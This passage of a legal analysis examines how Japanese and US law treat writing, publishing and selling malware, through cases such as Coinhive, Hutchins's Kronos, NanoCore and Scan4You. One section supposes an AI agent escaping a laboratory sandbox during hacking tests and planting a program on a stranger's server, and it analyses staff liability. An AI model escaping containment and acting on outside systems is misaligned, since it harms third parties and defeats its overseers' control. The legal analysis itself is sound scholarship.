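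The first test is whether the program acts against the user's intention. The court compares what the program does with what users in general should recognise that it does, taking into account its name, any explanation that comes with it and the ways people might use it. What a particular user believed does not matter. According to the drafters' note, a program that erases a hard disk is lawful if its publisher describes it properly, but can be a virus if someone disguises it as a notice from a government agency and emails it to people. All three courts decided this point against the website operator, because his site did not disclose the mining and most people had never heard of paying for a website that way.

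The second test is whether the program is socially unacceptable. The courts disagreed on this, although nobody disputed the facts. The High Court stressed that visitors gained nothing and had no chance to refuse. It dismissed the comparison with online advertising because people can see an advertisement, and thought it irrelevant that the slowdown was too small to notice. The Supreme Court considered the small effect on the computer important. It also reasoned that websites need income to distribute information, and that socially accepted advertising programs run without prior consent too and use about as much of the visitor's computer. It conceded that the operator could have acted more appropriately, but held that this did not make the code criminal.

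In acquitting him, the District Court also reasoned that going straight to criminal punishment seemed excessive because no public authority had warned website owners about mining. The High Court rejected this reasoning.

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, easily fails both tests. Unusual programs that annoy people or use their machines without doing much damage are harder to judge. Mieno finds the Supreme Court's framework still unclear and argues that the law should protect information security rather than public trust, which would probably require new legislation. The criticism is fair, because a programmer can hardly be expected to predict what is socially acceptable when the High Court and the Supreme Court disagreed on the same facts. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the argument that the law's wording was unconstitutionally vague.

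The acquittal also did not settle whether the operator had the purpose that the crime requires, because the Supreme Court decided the case on the nature of the code. The District Court had remarked that he did not have the purpose of running a program that he recognised as improper. The High Court disagreed in *不正指令電磁的記録保管被告事件* (2020), holding that he had the necessary purpose because he knew and accepted that the code would run without visitors' consent.

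### Ransomware written with generative AI

In March 2023 Ryuki Hayashi, a former factory worker from Kawasaki with no particular training in computing, assembled the source code of a ransomware program at home, using a computer and a smartphone. According to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), the program was meant to encrypt files and demand cryptocurrency. He asked several AI services, including an unofficial version of ChatGPT, for the pieces without revealing what he wanted them for. He later said the work took less than six hours.

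Police discovered the program only after arresting him in March 2024 over a SIM card obtained with false identification. They arrested him again on 27 May for creating a virus. Arab News reports that police believed the malware had done no damage because he had failed to obtain another program he needed to use it. Lacking that program was no defence, because the article covers source code that cannot yet run and does not require anyone to use it.

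The prosecution had little trouble proving purpose because Hayashi admitted that he had wanted to make money through ransomware, which means running it on other people's computers against their wishes. If he had kept silent, the prosecution would have had to infer his purpose from the code and his questions to the AI services. That would not have been very hard with a program that displays a ransom demand, but it could be much harder with one that only opens a remote connection.

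On 25 October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, so he would go to prison only if he offended again. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that the judge called his motives "selfish" and saw no room for leniency in them, but suspended the sentence because he had confessed and shown remorse. Pan (2024), summarizing the Yomiuri newspaper's coverage in *日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑*, adds that the court considered making a virus for money a serious crime in itself.

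His sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for only creating a virus that was never used. Prosecutors had asked for four years (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*), but the maximum for creating a virus is three. The court was therefore almost certainly also sentencing him for the SIM-card offences.

Later Japanese arrests over programs written with AI have involved actual attacks. In February 2025 police arrested three teenagers who had written a program to log in to a mobile phone company's system, then used it to take out phone contracts and resold them. AI had helped them make the program faster, but Trend Micro lists the charges as unauthorised access and computer fraud, not creating a virus. In July 2026 police re-arrested a 15-year-old from Saitama. TechNews' *AI 犯罪年齡下探！日本 15 歲少年用 ChatGPT 寫惡意程式，強制 4.6 萬人自動退會萬代串流會員*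 (2026) reports that he was suspected of using ChatGPT to write a program that cancelled about 46,000 memberships of a video streaming service. Hayashi's case remains the clearest example of a conviction for AI-written malware that its author never deployed.

### Publishing sample code

Investigators may suspect that an author who publishes attack code wants criminals to use it. In March 2018 a summary order imposed a 500,000 yen fine in the case of Wizard Bible, an online security magazine that had published sample attack code. The magazine closed soon afterwards. In another case, investigators suspected attempted use of an improper program, JavaScript that kept reopening a pop-up message. That case ended in May 2019 without a prosecution. *デジタル敗戦の一因か？* (2022), a presentation by the office of the legislator Taro Yamada, lists both among investigations that stifled innovation, along with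 Coinhive and the earlier prosecution of the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program.

Under the ministry's interpretation, a researcher who publishes an attack to explain it should be safe. Even giving a virus to someone who knows what it is counts as this crime only if the provider intends it to run on the computer of a third person who doesn't know. The risk grows when the researcher also encourages people to use the code. The Japan Network Security Association (JNSA), an industry body, gives an example in *サイバーセキュリティ事業における法令リスクとは* (2024). A security company's researcher comes under suspicion of this crime after including partly working malware in talks and blog posts, along with remarks that seem to invite people to use it.

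Summary orders settle cases without a trial and rarely explain the law, which makes it difficult to learn what conduct is criminal. Ueno (2023), in *コインハイブ事件と不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪*, notes that people in cases similar to Coinhive had already received final fines by summary order before the Supreme Court acquitted the one man who kept contesting the charge. Some of them may well have been fined for conduct that was not a crime.

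Security companies were worried even before Coinhive. In late 2017 police arrested a security firm employee whose job was to monitor file-sharing networks. Prosecutors dropped the case, but *情報セキュリティベンダに対する刑事法の萎縮的効果と法律*, by the lawyer Takahashi, describes firms as unsure whether their compliance rules would protect them and whether the police understood the technology. JNSA published a declaration of ethics for the industry in August 2019. This is good evidence that firms were anxious, but figures on how many researchers stopped publishing are hard to find.

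### An AI laboratory that means to stay in its sandbox

Suppose a laboratory in Japan tests an AI agent's hacking ability in a sandbox, and the agent escapes and plants a program on a stranger's server. To convict an employee of creating a virus, a prosecutor would first have to identify the virus. The agent itself is a doubtful candidate because its operators know what it can do and, according to the drafters' note, a useful program does not become a virus merely because somebody could misuse it. The planted program is a better candidate, but the agent wrote it on its own, so the staff had no purpose for it. The same problem arises under the Budapest Convention.

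Even if the agent counted as a virus, the prosecutor would have to prove that staff built or adapted it for the purpose of running it on an unwitting outsider's computer. Staff who mean the agent to run only on the laboratory's own machines have no such purpose, even if their carelessness about the sandbox lets it escape. The prosecutor would need evidence such as a message showing that staff wanted the agent to reach real companies, perhaps to make the test more realistic.

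The High Court's view in the Coinhive case would make the prosecutor's task somewhat easier, because the court treated knowing and accepting that the code would run without consent as enough. But the website operator had put his code where every visitor's computer would run it, and he earned money when it ran. A laboratory that knows its sandbox might leak is in a different position, and treating that awareness as purpose would come close to punishing recklessness, which the article does not mention. The laboratory would be more exposed if its staff knew that the agent had escaped the same sandbox on most earlier runs and restarted it without repairing anything.

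In that situation the crime of using a virus might fit better than the crime of creating one. The use offence requires only that somebody knowingly put the program where it could run on an unwitting person's computer, whatever the author's reason for making it. The drafters' discussion of bugs suggests that staff could be liable only for what they did after they understood the problem. Restarting the agent would count as an act, but it is less clear that failing to switch it off would. The ministry's examples of use, emailing an infected attachment and offering an infected file for download, both involve an act.

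## Writing and selling malware under United States federal law

No United States federal statute makes it a crime to write malware, so a student who writes a worm out of curiosity and keeps it on her laptop has not committed a federal crime. The country's reservation to the Budapest Convention left it free not to criminalize writing malware, and Congress has never created an offence like Japan's.

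To charge an author, prosecutors rely mainly on two other laws. The CFAA punishes intentional damage to computers, as well as attempts and conspiracies to cause it. A 1968 wiretapping law bans making and selling devices for secretly intercepting communications. In *United States v. Hutchins* (2017–2019), prosecutors used both against a man who wrote malware and left most of the selling to a partner.

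### Intentional damage under the CFAA

Under § 1030(a)(5)(A) of the CFAA, a person is guilty if he "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation.

The sender must transmit the code knowingly, so someone who unwittingly forwards an infected file is innocent. A "protected computer" is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically anything connected to the internet. It can be outside the United States if its use affects American commerce. The damage must also be "without authorisation", so a tester is not liable for wrecking her own machine, or a client's machine with the client's consent.

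Congress defined damage as anything that impairs the "integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Wiping a disk qualifies. Judge Stadtmueller noted in *United States v. Hutchins* that the appeals court above his had said flooding an email account may qualify too. Stealing a password is a harder case because the owner still has it and the computer still works. The defendant must also intend the damage. The CFAA has lesser offences for reckless or accidental damage, but they require intentional unauthorised access. The crime becomes a felony in certain circumstances, such as when it damages ten or more protected computers within a year.

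An author who never transmits the program falls outside this offence, however destructive the program is. The offence does not clearly cover a seller either. Emailing malware to a buyer is a transmission, but the buyer asked for it, and any damage to a victim comes later, when the buyer attacks.

Attempt and conspiracy cover conduct before the offence is complete. *When Insisting on the Letter of the Law*, an emptywheel blog post on the Hutchins case, quotes Magistrate Judge Nancy Joseph's test for attempt, which is close to the Model Penal Code's and requires intent and a substantial step towards the offence. An author with no plan to attack is therefore not guilty of attempt.

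To prove conspiracy, the prosecution must show that an agreement existed, that the defendant knowingly joined it intending to advance it, and that a conspirator acted to further it. That act need not itself be a crime, so if two people agree to attack somebody with a program, writing it can be enough to complete the conspiracy. The author can be guilty even if he leaves the attack to his partner. But the two must have agreed to damage computers, and agreeing to sell software is not obviously the same thing.

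### The ban on interception devices

Section 2512 of the federal criminal code comes much closer to an offence of making or selling a tool. It punishes anyone who intentionally makes, assembles, possesses or sells a device, knowing or having reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. Sending such a device across state lines or advertising it is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2022) with Carlos Guerrero, who sold hacking equipment and services in Mexico and the United States, sets out the section's wording on making and selling.

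A maker commits this crime if he had reason to know that the design was primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications, even if nobody ever intercepts anything. This standard is closer to negligence than to intent, whereas the Budapest Convention requires that he want customers to break the law. The "primarily useful" test protects the makers of ordinary network tools, much as "designed or adapted primarily" does in the Convention.

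The offence covers only interception, so it does not apply to a worm that wipes disks. The prosecution must also show that the device or one of its components has travelled or will travel through the mail or in interstate or foreign commerce. A programmer who writes a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) and never lets it leave her own computer may therefore not be liable.

Whether software can be a "device" is disputed. Congress defined the term as "any device or apparatus which can be used to intercept" a communication. In *Potter v. Havlice* (2008), a federal court in Ohio considered Activity Monitor, a program marketed for watching one's child or spouse online. The court dismissed the claim because § 2512 gave no right to sue. It added that the program was not a device, because it was not a piece of equipment and could not intercept anything until someone installed it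 on a computer.

In 2016 the Sixth Circuit took a broader view of liability in *Luis v. Zang*. A husband had used a monitoring program to capture his wife's online conversations with another man, who sued the program's maker. The court let the case go ahead and, according to Fenwick's *The Sixth Circuit Expands Potential Federal Wiretap Act Liability* (2016), held that a company is sufficiently engaged in interception if it runs a cloud service to support the wiretapping software it sells. The decision does not fully resolve the issue in *Potter*, because the program in *Luis* was already installed and working. ZwillGen's *Court Rejects Website as a Device Under Wiretap Act* describes another civil case in which a court held that the defendant's websites were not devices, though a website is rather different from a program built for spying.

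Under the *Potter* view, selling a phone with spyware already installed is a crime, while selling the same spyware as a download is not. That result is odd, but courts are supposed to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the Congress that passed this one was thinking of hidden microphones and telephone taps.

### The 2017 charges against Marcus Hutchins

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for finding the "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry, a ransomware worm that had badly disrupted England's hospitals. That August, FBI agents arrested him at the Las Vegas airport as he was going home from a hackers' conference.

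The charges had nothing to do with WannaCry. They concerned Kronos, a "banking trojan" that recorded usernames and passwords on infected computers and sent them to whoever controlled it. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017), prosecutors brought six counts against Hutchins and a partner whose name they withheld:

- conspiracy to damage ten or more protected computers
- advertising an interception device
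- sending one in interstate or foreign commerce
- selling one
- endeavouring to intercept other people's keystrokes, or to get someone else to do so
- attempting to damage ten or more protected computers

Prosecutors alleged that Hutchins created Kronos and that he and his partner later updated it. As Hutchins's lawyers pointed out in *Hutchins Motion* (2018), prosecutors attributed every other act they listed to the partner: demonstrating the program in a video, advertising it on internet forums, selling a copy for about $2,000 and offering to disguise it from antivirus software. Prosecutors did not allege that Hutchins had infected anybody's computer.

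The day after the arrest, Orin Kerr asked in *The Kronos indictment* (2017) whether it is a crime to create and sell malware. Kerr is a law professor who used to work on computer crime at the Justice Department. Techdirt's *The Indictment Against Malware Researcher Marcus Hutchines Is Really Weird* quotes his analysis at length.

On the conspiracy count, Kerr thought the government would have to prove that the partners' goal was to damage computers. From the indictment, their goal seemed to be selling malware. If they did not care what buyers did with it as long as the buyers paid, Kerr found it hard to see how they could have had the purpose of causing damage. The government would also have to address the buyer's deliberate attack, which would come between the sale and the damage. Kerr raised both objections to the attempt count as well. On the three device counts, he noted that prosecutors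 rarely used the law, and cited *Potter* as a sign that they might have trouble showing that Kronos was a device. He called the government's theory "fairly aggressive", but would not call the indictment an overreach before the facts were known.

The objection about intent seems the stronger of the two. Neither attempt nor conspiracy requires that any damage happen, and two people can agree to cause damage through their customers. But American courts usually understand both crimes to require that the defendants want the damage.

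Kerr's objections also apply to the count of endeavouring to intercept keystrokes, since the buyer would do the intercepting. Hutchins's lawyers later made that argument.

### The motions to dismiss and the second indictment

In spring 2018 Hutchins asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyers argued that Kronos stole data without damaging computers, that software was not a device, and that prosecutors were confusing the sale of a program with its effects. emptywheel's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr's Arguments* (2018) summarises the motions and quotes the exchange that followed.

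The government replied that it was common knowledge that people write malware to disrupt or damage, and cited the Oxford English Dictionary. The defence answered that malware is not contraband under the CFAA, that the word does not appear in the statute, and that what matters is how somebody uses a program. They added that the indictment defined malware in terms of unauthorised access, not damage.

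Prosecutors conceded a drafting error and obtained a new indictment in June 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2018) redefined malware as malicious code "intended to damage a computer". It also extended the alleged conspiracy back to 2012 to include UPAS Kit, an earlier program with similar functions, and raised the counts from six to ten. The new counts included conspiracy to commit wire fraud and lying to the FBI about when Hutchins had learned that his code was in Kronos.

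Prosecutors also added two aims to the conspiracy charge: breaking into computers to obtain information for financial gain, and interception. This was probably the most useful change for them, because someone who steals passwords through Kronos plainly gains unauthorised access, whether or not copying data counts as damage.

In the new indictment, prosecutors alleged that Hutchins had played a larger part in the sales. They said he had helped to promote Kronos with the video, referred customers to his partner, and sent a copy to a man in California who he knew was involved in breaking into shops' payment systems and cash machines.

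In October 2018 Joseph recommended denying all the motions. She held that calling the programs malware, and defining malware as code intended to damage a computer, was enough to allege an intent to cause damage. She left it to the jury to decide how the programs related to physical devices, and thought that excluding all software from the Wiretap Act would be "hyper-technical". emptywheel objected that she was letting prosecutors invent new meanings for the law that the defendant could disprove only at trial. The new definition didn't change what Kronos did or what Hutchins wanted, but at that stage an American judge normally asks only whether the indictment covers every element of the crime, not whether the prosecution can prove them.

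In February 2019 Stadtmueller agreed with her and denied the motions. He was firmer than she had been that software could be a device, siding with the majority of courts that had considered the question. He relied partly on the word "mechanism", which he thought was broad enough to cover a program. He attributed the word to the Act's definition of a device, but it does not appear there. It comes from the dictionary definition of "device" that the Ohio court had quoted in *Potter*, where the judge had reached the opposite conclusion. Stadtmueller left intent and causation for the trial.

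### An author in another country

Hutchins lived in the United Kingdom when he worked on the programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Man Charged for His Role in Creating the Kronos Banking Trojan*, listed Canada, Germany, Poland, France and the United Kingdom among the countries whose banking systems Kronos had targeted, but not the United States. *Is The Hutchins Indictment Over Malware Unconstitutional?* (Dissent, 2017) quotes the lawyer Alex Berengaut, who argued that prosecuting Hutchins in America under any statute might violate his constitutional rights. Several appeals courts require a sufficient connection between a foreign defendant and the United States.

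The government cited a sale in Wisconsin and the copy that Hutchins had sent to California. Defence lawyers objected that the first indictment did not mention the California copy. After prosecutors redrafted it, Stadtmueller found the connection adequate, reasoning that if Hutchins had promoted malware to people in Wisconsin, he could foresee standing trial there.

The Wisconsin buyers were FBI informants. One bought UPAS Kit for $1,500 in 2012, and another bought Kronos for $2,000 in 2015. Investigators can apparently help bring a foreign malware seller within an American court's reach by arranging for someone in the court's district to buy a copy.

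### The plea and the sentence

In April 2019 Hutchins pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count and to one count of advertising an interception device. Prosecutors agreed to drop the other eight counts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2019), he admitted that he had helped create UPAS Kit and Kronos and sell them with a partner who called himself "Vinny", and that the two had agreed to share the profits.

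Hutchins's online chats made the case against him much stronger than it had looked in 2017. In November 2014 he told the man in California that he had expected to make around $100,000 a year from Kronos but had made only $8,000 from five sales. He said he would not sell it without Vinny because selling it himself was "too risky". He later helped the man get Kronos working on his computer.

He also admitted that installing either program impaired the integrity and availability of data on the victim's computer, so the court never had to decide whether stealing data is damage. He accepted that people had used Kronos since 2014 to infect computers around the world and steal banking information. Even so, much of the evidence fits Kerr's description of people who wanted to sell as many copies as possible. A jury might have inferred that the sellers wanted the copies to work on victims, since customers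 would be unlikely to keep buying a banking trojan that failed, but the prosecution would have had to defend that inference at trial.

On 26 July 2019 Stadtmueller sentenced Hutchins to time served and a year of supervised release, with no fine. Courthouse News reports that he could have received up to ten years in prison. The judge weighed the crimes against his work in stopping WannaCry and said that Hutchins had "turned a corner" before his arrest. Prosecutors said the losses were difficult to quantify and that Kronos was still in circulation. Few malware authors have stopped a worldwide attack, so his sentence is a poor guide to what others would receive.

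### What the plea left undecided

Hutchins gave up the right to argue on appeal that the conduct he had admitted fell outside the statutes. His case therefore left four questions open:

- Does a person who sells malware for money, without caring what buyers do with it, intend to damage computers?
- Does a program that only copies data "damage" the computer it runs on?
- Is a program a "device" before anyone has installed it?
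- How strong a connection to the United States must a foreign author have?

Stadtmueller had given a view on the third and ruled on the fourth, but only in deciding whether the case could go to trial, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

The defence lawyer Tor Ekeland worried about how the plea would affect other programmers. He told Dissent (2019), in *Marcus Hutchins' plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code*, that it was unclear how Kronos differed legally from lawful software with similar functions, such as the keyloggers large companies use. He expected the outcome to encourage similar prosecutions.

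The "primarily useful" test partly answers him. Kronos hid inside legitimate programs, evaded antivirus software and targeted banking details, whereas a company that tests its own systems with a keylogger has consent. Firms that sell hidden monitoring software to the public face a greater risk, because their customers are often paying for the concealment.

### Convictions for selling spyware

Prosecutors had already used § 2512 against the seller of a phone app. In 2014 Hammad Akbar pleaded guilty to advertising and selling StealthGenie, which let buyers secretly listen to calls and read messages on someone else's phone. Voice of America describes this as the first criminal conviction for advertising and selling mobile spyware. Akbar paid a $500,000 fine and surrendered the source code.

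In 2026, Bryan Fleming became the next stalkerware maker to be convicted. Stalkerware is spyware that people install to watch a partner or somebody else they know. Fleming ran pcTattletale, which recorded video of everything that happened on a victim's device and let the buyer watch it through an online dashboard. According to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*, he advertised directly to people who wanted to spy on spouses or partners, and an undercover agent posed as a marketing affiliate and customer.

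Fleming pleaded guilty in January to one count under § 2512. In April a judge in San Diego sentenced him to supervised release and a $5,000 fine, with no prison time beyond the day he had spent in custody after his arrest. According to heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court*, his lawyer said he had not known before then that stalkerware was illegal. Ignorance of the law would not have been a defence. He kept the business going until 2024.

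Akbar and Fleming both pleaded guilty, as Hutchins had, so no appeals court had to decide whether their software was a device. The question still seems to be open in criminal cases. Fleming's case would have been a poor test, because his company also ran the service that stored the recordings, much like the maker in *Luis v. Zang*. A better test would be a case against an author who hands over a program and has nothing more to do with it.

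### State law

States have their own computer crime and wiretapping laws, whose elements can differ a good deal, and an author who has broken no federal law may still have broken one of these. Section 632(a) of California's Penal Code, for example, makes it a crime to use an "electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop upon or record" a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. It applies to the person who uses the device, whereas § 2512 also applies to its maker. The meaning of "device" has been an issue under California law too. In a lawsuit over call software made by the company Invoca, a U.S. District Court had to consider whether the software was a device under section 632(a).

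## Liability for what buyers and users do with the software

If a programmer sells a remote-control tool and some buyers use it to steal, American prosecutors can charge him with their crimes, either for aiding and abetting them or for conspiring with them. Both charges depend largely on what he wanted his customers to do.

### Aiding, abetting and conspiring

Judge Diaz (2020), in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars*, applied the Supreme Court's test for aiding and abetting, which requires an act that furthers the offence and an intention to help bring it about. The act can be lawful in itself, such as selling a program, so most cases are about intent. The test comes from *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), in which the Court held that a person who actively takes part in a criminal scheme, knowing its extent and character, has the necessary intent.

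A member of a conspiracy need not know the whole plan or everyone in it, so a seller can conspire with customers whose names he never learns. Since *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), federal courts have held each conspirator guilty of the foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan.

Aiding and abetting requires a completed crime, so prosecutors have to rely on conspiracy or attempt if an author's customers have not yet attacked anybody. They sometimes charge a conspiracy to aid and abet. In *United States v. Superior Growers Supply* (1992), the government accused the owner of a garden supply shop of conspiring to help people grow marijuana. The appeals court found the indictment defective because it did not allege that he knew of an actual crime and meant to further it. Courts have not settled whether a conspiracy to aid and abet also requires the crime to take place.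 The court in Diaz's case did not decide the point because it would not have changed the result.

### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

A seller can know that some customers are criminals without wanting them to succeed. In *Rosemond*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a gun shop owner who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how the buyer will use it. The Court declined to say what facts, if any, would make the owner an accomplice.

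Older conspiracy cases give some guidance. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat suppliers of sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy merely because they had made the sales. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler that had encouraged bulk orders with discounts and sold a country doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. Sugar has many innocent uses and anyone can buy it, whereas morphine was already a restricted drug. The jury could infer from the wholesaler's knowledge, the quantities and the sales methods that it had joined the doctor's scheme.

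A seller's knowledge that some buyers are criminals is evidence of intent, and the strength of that evidence depends on the product. If he knows that nearly every buyer is a criminal, he can hardly claim he hoped for honest ones, but the claim is quite plausible if he knows that only one buyer in a thousand is.

### Taylor Huddleston and NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote and sold NanoCore, a remote administration tool, or RAT. Buyers could use it to steal passwords, emails and instant messages from a computer and switch on its webcam without the owner noticing. (Critics expand the same initials as "remote access trojan".)

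Huddleston's arrest became a cause among programmers after the Daily Beast ran a story headlined "FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One". Krebs on Security (2017) examined his account alongside the indictment. Huddleston said he had written NanoCore for ordinary remote administration and was shocked to find criminals using it. When customers boasted online of illegal use, he revoked their licences. He also complained of a double standard, since criminals had abused commercial products such as TeamViewer for years without the FBI raiding the companies that made them.

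But he had marketed NanoCore on Hackforums, a site full of inexperienced hackers looking for ready-made tools. Allison Nixon, a security researcher who had studied the forum, said that a developer who sold a RAT there while scolding people for spying was at best extraordinarily naive.

Another Huddleston product, Net Seal, made that explanation harder to believe. It was a licensing system that other programmers used to collect payments and prevent copying. One of those programmers, Zachary Shames, sold a keylogger called Limitless and pleaded guilty in January 2017. Prosecutors alleged that Shames had made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston, and that the two had distributed Limitless to more than 3,000 people, who used it to break into over 16,000 computers. Huddleston maintained that a program that logs users' addresses and blocks their access prevents crime. Nixon replied that the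 blocking was part of the payment system, because it stopped customers from copying the malware or cancelling their payments.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, and in February 2018 a judge in Virginia sentenced him to 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), he admitted that he intended his products to be used maliciously. That release puts the number of computers that NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect in the tens of thousands, while the local prosecutors' *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) puts it above 100,000. After his admission, no court had to decide whether NanoCore without Net Seal would have been enough to convict him.

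### Colton Grubbs and LuminosityLink

Colton Grubbs, of Kentucky, sold a similar tool called LuminosityLink for $39.99. According to his plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, he had over 6,000 customers between 2015 and 2017. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 8,600.

Grubbs described LuminosityLink as a legitimate tool for systems administrators, but his advertisements emphasised that a buyer could install it remotely without any notification and stop security software from finding or removing it. Buyers could record keystrokes, watch people through their cameras, and use victims' computers to earn virtual currency at the victims' expense and to attack other computers. An administrator might want some of these functions, but it is hard to imagine an honest one wanting to earn virtual currency at someone else's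 expense.

The plea agreement gives more detail on how Grubbs dealt with customers. He answered private messages from buyers asking how to control victims' computers without detection, and advised customers on other software that would help them hide. He also organised a volunteer support team of at least nineteen forum members, knowing that many of the people they helped needed the advice to break into computers. When PayPal banned him for selling malware, another user collected the payments for him.

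In July 2017 Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search his flat. He warned the man collecting his payments to "clean your room", gave his laptop to his roommate to hide in a car, and removed the hard drives from his desktop. Three days later he moved more than 114 bitcoin to new addresses. Concealment like this makes a claim of innocent purpose much less persuasive, though it does not prove what someone intended when he wrote the program.

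The charge was conspiracy to gain unauthorised access and obtain information, so nobody had to argue, as lawyers did in the Hutchins case, about whether stealing a password causes damage. Grubbs also had to forfeit the proceeds, including the bitcoin, then worth more than $725,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes*. The 30 months also covered money laundering and hiding evidence, so they overstate the usual sentence for selling the tool.

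### Ruslans Bondars and Scan4You

Unlike Huddleston and Grubbs, Ruslans Bondars went to trial. He lived in Latvia and ran Scan4You with Jurijs Martisevs. The service let customers check whether antivirus programs would detect a file. Lawful scanning services do the same, but they share their findings with antivirus companies and tell their users so. Scan4You promised anonymity and shared nothing, so a malware developer could keep altering a program until no scanner detected it.

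Bondars's service, Scan4You, cannot itself break into anything. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes a customer who used it to test malware that thieves then used to take about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States. Another customer used Scan4You to help develop Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers. Citadel's developer connected it directly to Scan4You through an interface the service offered for that purpose.

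Bondars argued that he had built Scan4You for legitimate purposes, never spoke to its customers and knew nothing of any individual's plans. Prosecutors relied on advertisements on hacking forums, advertisements for malware on Scan4You's own site, and the two men's messages. When Martisevs told him in 2013 that American authorities were investigating the service, Bondars answered that they needed to be discreet. After reading that British police had arrested a partner, they discussed scaling back but carried on. Martisevs testified that they had used Scan4You to develop their own malware.

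In May 2018 a jury convicted Bondars of two conspiracies and of aiding and abetting computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding and abetting wire fraud. He received 168 months in prison. The judge found losses of $20.5 billion, which probably explains much of the gap between his sentence and the other two men's.

On appeal Bondars argued that the trial judge should have told the jury that merely selling something to a customer is not conspiring with him. Diaz held that other instructions had already conveyed this, since the jury had to find that Bondars knew the purpose of the agreement and deliberately joined it, and that in any case jurors were unlikely to have convicted him over innocent sales. Bondars also objected that the verdict form required him to know only of "a" crime, not "the" crime. This objection failed too, because the form also required that he intended to further that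 particular intrusion.

On intent, Diaz relied on a 1985 case about a man who sold blank plastic cards to middlemen, who turned them into counterfeit credit cards. The seller never forged or used a card himself, but he kept supplying them knowing that nobody would buy them except to use or resell them illegally, so a jury could infer that he intended the fraud. Diaz thought a jury could draw the same inference about Bondars, and in January 2020 the court upheld all of Bondars's convictions. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of the court.

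The inference about the blank cards needs care because some people may want an anonymous scanner for honest reasons. A company, for example, may not want to share a confidential file. The argument works against Bondars because of the messages and his own use of the service. It would be much weaker against someone who had built an anonymous scanner, offered it to security firms and seen criminals join later.

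### What turned the tools into crimes

Selling remote access software is legal in the United States, as Krebs on Security points out, and the programs these men sold shared features with products that companies buy every day. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not think the charges against Huddleston implied that selling a RAT is illegal. He thought such cases depended on who knew what and when, and that no precise set of facts determines when a lawful sale becomes a criminal conspiracy.

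The most damaging evidence against an author is help given to a customer who has revealed a criminal plan, because the author then knows of a particular crime and chooses to further it. Grubbs's private messages are the clearest example. Features that only an intruder would want are the next most damaging, especially if the author advertises them. A stake in the customers' success, such as Huddleston's fees from Shames, helps explain why an author would want the crimes to continue.

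Advertising on a hackers' forum is weaker evidence, since security professionals and curious teenagers also read such forums, and making money from the software is weaker still. A policy against misuse can count in an author's favour, but it will help him little if he enforces it only against customers who embarrass him publicly.

### Tornado Cash and code that runs by itself

Huddleston could revoke a licence and Bondars could shut down his website, but the founders of Tornado Cash could no longer stop their program. Tornado Cash is a mixer for Ethereum, a public blockchain on which anyone can trace payments. Users pay a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that shows they made a deposit but not which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, and in 2020 the founders gave up the power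 to change them.

Criminals used the pools alongside people who wanted financial privacy. In August 2023 American prosecutors charged two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The prosecutors alleged that Tornado Cash had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, including hundreds of millions for Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation under US sanctions.

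Storm's lawyers argued that he never held users' money and could not have stopped a transfer. The code worked without an operator, but the founders had kept running a business around it. Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders still controlled and earned, including tokens that stood to gain from Tornado Cash's popularity and a website that most people used to reach the pools.

On 6 August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the other two counts, which prosecutors remained free to retry. Before the verdict, prosecutors had dropped their argument on the conspiracy count that he should have registered the business. They relied instead on a part of the statute that covers transmitting money the defendant knows to come from crime. This count therefore depended largely on what Storm knew,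 whereas aiding and abetting requires purpose. That difference may be why the jurors could agree on it. In September 2025 Storm asked the judge to set aside the conviction.

Two weeks after the verdict Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told an industry meeting that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the department would not approve new charges under the provision used against Storm where software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users and gives nobody else control of their money. His statement offers programmers some reassurance, but it is charging policy, which a later official can withdraw and courts do not have to follow. It also leaves open what counts as ill intent, which lawyers had argued over in nearly all these cases.

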